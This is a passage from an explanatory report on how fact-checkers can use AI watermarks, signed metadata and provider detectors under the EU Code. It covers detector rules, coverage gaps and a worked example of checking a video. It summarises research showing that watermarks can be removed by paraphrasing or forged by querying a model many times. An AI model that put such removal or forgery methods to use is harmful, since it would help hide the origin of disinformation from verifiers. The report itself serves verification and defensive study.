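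Studies disagree about how well text watermarks survive paraphrasing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that paraphrased text often keeps enough of the original wording for a detector to recognise the watermark. Other work that Puccetti reviewed found that the watermark can disappear when a second AI system rewrites the text. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any strong watermark without making the text worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested that attack in 2025 and found that watermarks could resist it in practice, which suggests that removal can be harder than the theory implies.

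Forgery is also a realistic threat. Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could learn enough about a watermarked model's hidden pattern to imitate it by querying the model many times. For fact-checkers, this means that even a clear watermark result does not prove that the provider's system wrote all, or any, of the text.

Researchers who study content other than text have reached similar conclusions. Hanqing Guo of the University of Hawaii at Mānoa told The Innovator that no watermark is perfectly robust in practice and that determined attackers can eventually break one, though this is an expert's judgement and not a measurement. Watermarks are therefore most useful for the large amount of content that people copy, crop and share without trying to hide where it came from. They offer much weaker protection against a skilled disinformation campaign, which can also use a generator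 that adds no marks.

### Which companies now watermark text?

Text watermarks have moved from research into some of the most widely used chatbots. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, Anthropic puts invisible statistical watermarks in Claude's text, and Google uses its SynthID system in Gemini. Anthropic's watermark is newer, introduced only days before City AM published *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’*.

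SynthID builds on the green-list idea but uses several lists for each token. In Puccetti's example, the model generates eight candidates for the next token. One list reduces them to four, a second to two, and a third to one. A detector can check the text against all three lists, which makes the watermark more robust than one based on a single list.

OpenAI supports the Code but has moved more slowly. After the AI Act's marking rules took effect, CEPA wrote that the company was still testing watermarks in ChatGPT's responses.

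## What can fact-checkers do with the marks that providers add?

A fact-checker can learn from a mark that a particular company's system made or altered a file. This partly makes up for the lack of an original source, which Bontcheva and colleagues called "a complete disruption" to verification work. But the mark identifies only the system, not who used it or who wrote the caption.

### What can the plugin read?

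Many fact-checkers would start with the InVID-WeVerify plugin, which the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) develops. It had 150,000 weekly users by September 2025, according to Teyssou and colleagues. The models in its synthetic-image detector come from CERTH, a Greek research centre, and the University of Naples Federico II. Sheffield runs the server that connects users to such services.

Sheffield also develops the Verification Assistant, a part of the plugin that examines a web page and reports six signals, including persuasion techniques, signs of AI-generated text and earlier fact-checks. Milner, Foster and colleagues argue in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* that people without technical training often can't use the underlying language models on their own. Bontcheva is one of the paper's seven authors.

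The image detector shows its result on a coloured gauge, and the developers treat a score of 70% or more as generally reliable. The plugin stores these high-scoring results. If someone later submits a very similar image that scores lower, perhaps because of compression, the plugin also shows the earlier result. This helps with degraded copies, but one false positive can mislead everyone who later checks a similar image. Teyssou and colleagues said they had only partly solved this problem.

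Checkers also need to understand what a score means. Bontcheva and colleagues cited a survey of European verification practitioners in which 79% reported a "high" need for AI services with trustworthy-AI features. They particularly wanted explanations of results, openness about how a service works, and technical robustness. The white paper does not give the number of respondents, so the exact percentage means little, but vera.ai's user tests also suggest that users need help interpreting results. Users often skimmed the screen and misjudged results, so the developers put the main conclusion first and the details underneath.

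During those tests, fact-checkers repeatedly asked for C2PA information. The plugin has read C2PA metadata since August 2025 and warns users when the metadata names an AI generator. The developers listed watermark detection only as future work. The Chrome Web Store page for the April 2026 version, *Fake news debunker InVID WeVerify VeraAI*, lists no reader for AI companies' watermarks, so fact-checkers probably still have to use each company's own detector.

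### What does the Code give checkers?

In the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues require every signatory to offer a free detector for each kind of mark it uses. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must have free access with no limit on volume, but signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge other people who make very large numbers of requests.

A signatory can publish instructions for building a detector, supply the software or run an online service. A newsroom with the instructions or the software can check a confidential file on its own computers. If an online service requires an upload, the signatory must delete the content immediately after the check, though it may briefly keep minimal data for security.

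Google's public detector shows how these rules may cause problems. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the detector bars bulk queries and keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours after deleting an upload. The Code encourages companies to limit request rates, because attackers can use a detector to practise removing marks. But Google has signed the Code, so it must still give fact-checkers a way to run as many checks as they need.

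The rules are different for watermarks in free-form text. Signatories may close those detectors to the public, because weak results could mislead people, but must admit verified experts, including journalists and fact-checkers. The restriction must end once better techniques become standard. The concern seems reasonable given the figures for OpenAI's new watermark in Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. With a target of wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked texts, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages. Detection falls to 17% when someone changes a quarter of the words. OpenAI said in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, that access to the detector would start with researchers, a narrower group than the Code's list of experts.

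Where technically feasible, every result must also show the kind of evidence behind it. Fact-checkers can then tell a valid signature on metadata from a forensic estimate, which deserves much less weight. They can also download a signed record containing a hash of the file, the detector's address or other identifier, and the time. If someone later disputes the article, the newsroom can show which file it checked and what result it got. The record does not prove that the detector was right, and its hash won't match a recompressed copy of the same video.

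### How many detectors must a checker try?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reviewed five companies' detectors after the summer of 2026. The table shows its findings (EBU, 2026).

| Company | What the detector looks for | Does it check video? | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID watermark | Yes, up to 100 MB | Missed a Google AI image in a photo of a screen |
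| OpenAI | SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata | No | Cannot recognise output from before OpenAI added watermarks |
| Meta | Meta's own watermark | Yes, up to 50 MB | Missed some Meta AI images after cropping |
| TikTok | C2PA metadata and watermarks | Yes, up to 100 MB | May miss content with stripped or degraded marks |
| Nvidia | Statistical traces, with no mark needed | Yes, up to 100 MB in the demo | Gave mixed results in the EBU's tests |

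IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, notes that checkers currently have to try each watermark system in turn. The number of systems could become unmanageable. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and watermark its output with separate keys. Someone who finds a suspicious post would then have to consult a hundred detectors.

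Working Group 1 originally wanted a single solution. According to Cooley, the second draft required providers to cooperate on one detection interface that anyone could run on their own computer, with a shared directory of detectors behind it. In the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues instead require each signatory to adopt at least one of four solutions by 2 February 2027:

- a common query method, so that software can send a file to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers
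- a public signpost in the content, which anyone can read and which identifies the right detector
- a shared detector, built by a group of signatories and open to any other signatory that wants to join
- another solution that works comparably well across signatories.

A signpost would be the quickest solution to Hof's problem, since the checker would need only one detector. But anyone who wants to hide a video's origin has a reason to remove the signpost too. A common query method could still work without a signpost, but the checker would have to send requests to many companies. Because signatories can choose different solutions, checkers may still have to combine several partial systems after the deadline.

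Companies have made some progress. OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID watermark. Rijo reports that Google's detector, which opened to the public in October 2026, now covers four companies. Of these tools, it is the closest to a shared detector, but it covers only companies that use Google's watermark. OpenAI's own tool checked only OpenAI content at launch, and the company said it aimed to support checks across platforms in the following months. Indicator, a publication for digital investigators, welcomed the Google and OpenAI tools as a help to investigators and the public, but warned about the limits of watermarks and metadata.

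### Following one video through the process

Suppose a fact-checker in Sofia receives a video of the flooded metro station through a messaging app. Nobody knows who filmed it, and the caption says dozens of passengers have drowned.

The checker saves the file and asks the sender for the original, because forwarding may have compressed the video and removed its metadata. They then use the plugin to split the video into key frames and search for earlier copies. They also search the Database of Known Fakes, a vera.ai tool with about 190,000 searchable claims. If a frame appears in an old news report about a flood in another city, the checker can show that the caption is false without looking for a mark.

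If the searches find nothing, the checker looks for signed metadata. *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2025) describes an official online verifier that runs in the user's browser, so the video never leaves their computer. If the file has no metadata left, the checker tries the Google, Meta and TikTok detectors. OpenAI's detector did not accept video when the EBU reviewed it, but some journalists upload screenshots from a video instead.

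If Google's detector finds a watermark, that is strong evidence that a system using SynthID generated or altered at least part of the video, although a skilled attacker might have forged the mark. It does not show that the whole scene is fake, since a passenger could have filmed a real flood and used an AI tool to brighten the picture. The Code allows detectors to show which parts AI changed, but does not require it.

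If no detector finds a mark, the video may be authentic, but it may also come from a generator that adds no marks or have lost its mark before reaching the checker. OpenAI's tool gives no definite result in such cases. Suppose that 50 of every 100 videos the checker receives are AI-made, and that detectors find marks in 30 of those 50 and never flag authentic videos. Of the 70 videos with no detected mark, 20 would still be AI-made, so a negative result would lower the chance that a video is AI-made from 50% to 29%. If fewer generators added marks, a negative result would lower that chance by less.

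Neither result shows whether anyone drowned, because people can illustrate a real accident with an AI-made video or attach an invented death toll to authentic footage. The checker still has to call the metro operator and the emergency services, and look for other witnesses.

### Who has signed, and what do the marks miss?

On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) counted 103 signatories to the section on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and also the image-generator company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, Adobe, Amazon, ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

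A company that hasn't signed the Code may still mark its content. Adobe helped to develop C2PA, and ByteDance owns TikTok, which has its own detector. The legal duty also applies to non-signatories, and the European Commission says they must show national authorities that their methods are adequate. But checkers cannot rely on these companies to do the more specific things the Code promises, such as offering unlimited free checks or finding a way to work across detectors by February.

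Some people will ignore the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* makes this objection to OpenAI's marks, which "will do nothing to address images from less scrupulous sources". The Code doesn't really solve this problem, since it binds only those who sign. Authorities can act against companies that offer unmarked generators in the EU, but will struggle to stop private users of open-weight models.

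The Code partly addresses the problem of companies that offer open-weight models as a service. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage developers to add model-level watermarks and ask them to supply a matching detector before releasing a model. If all the companies in Hof's example used the developer's watermark and detector, a checker would need to make one query instead of a hundred. However, the Code only encourages these measures, and DeepSeek has not signed it. Other signatories' terms of use or documentation must forbid removing metadata marks from output, but developers of open-source systems need only alert users to good practice.

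Marks can also disappear from content made by companies that follow every rule. The EBU reports that internet users have created tools that purportedly remove SynthID watermarks. The Code encourages but does not require signatories that run online platforms to preserve metadata. Forensic detection, its other response to the loss of marks, is also optional.

The Code does not cover authentic footage with a false caption, because it deals only with content that AI has generated or altered. Signed metadata from cameras could help. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that C2PA records can include the time and place of filming, which could reveal that footage presented as a new flood shows an old one. They see such authentication and the detection of fakes as complementary.

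AFP (2025) tested the idea on its own photographs during the 2024 US elections. A prototype Nikon camera signed each picture as the photographer took it, and AFP added an invisible watermark before distribution. Anyone with the plugin could decode the watermark and compare the published picture with the original. Fact-checkers can use this method to authenticate a news agency's photographs, but not a passenger's video from a phone that doesn't sign its recordings.
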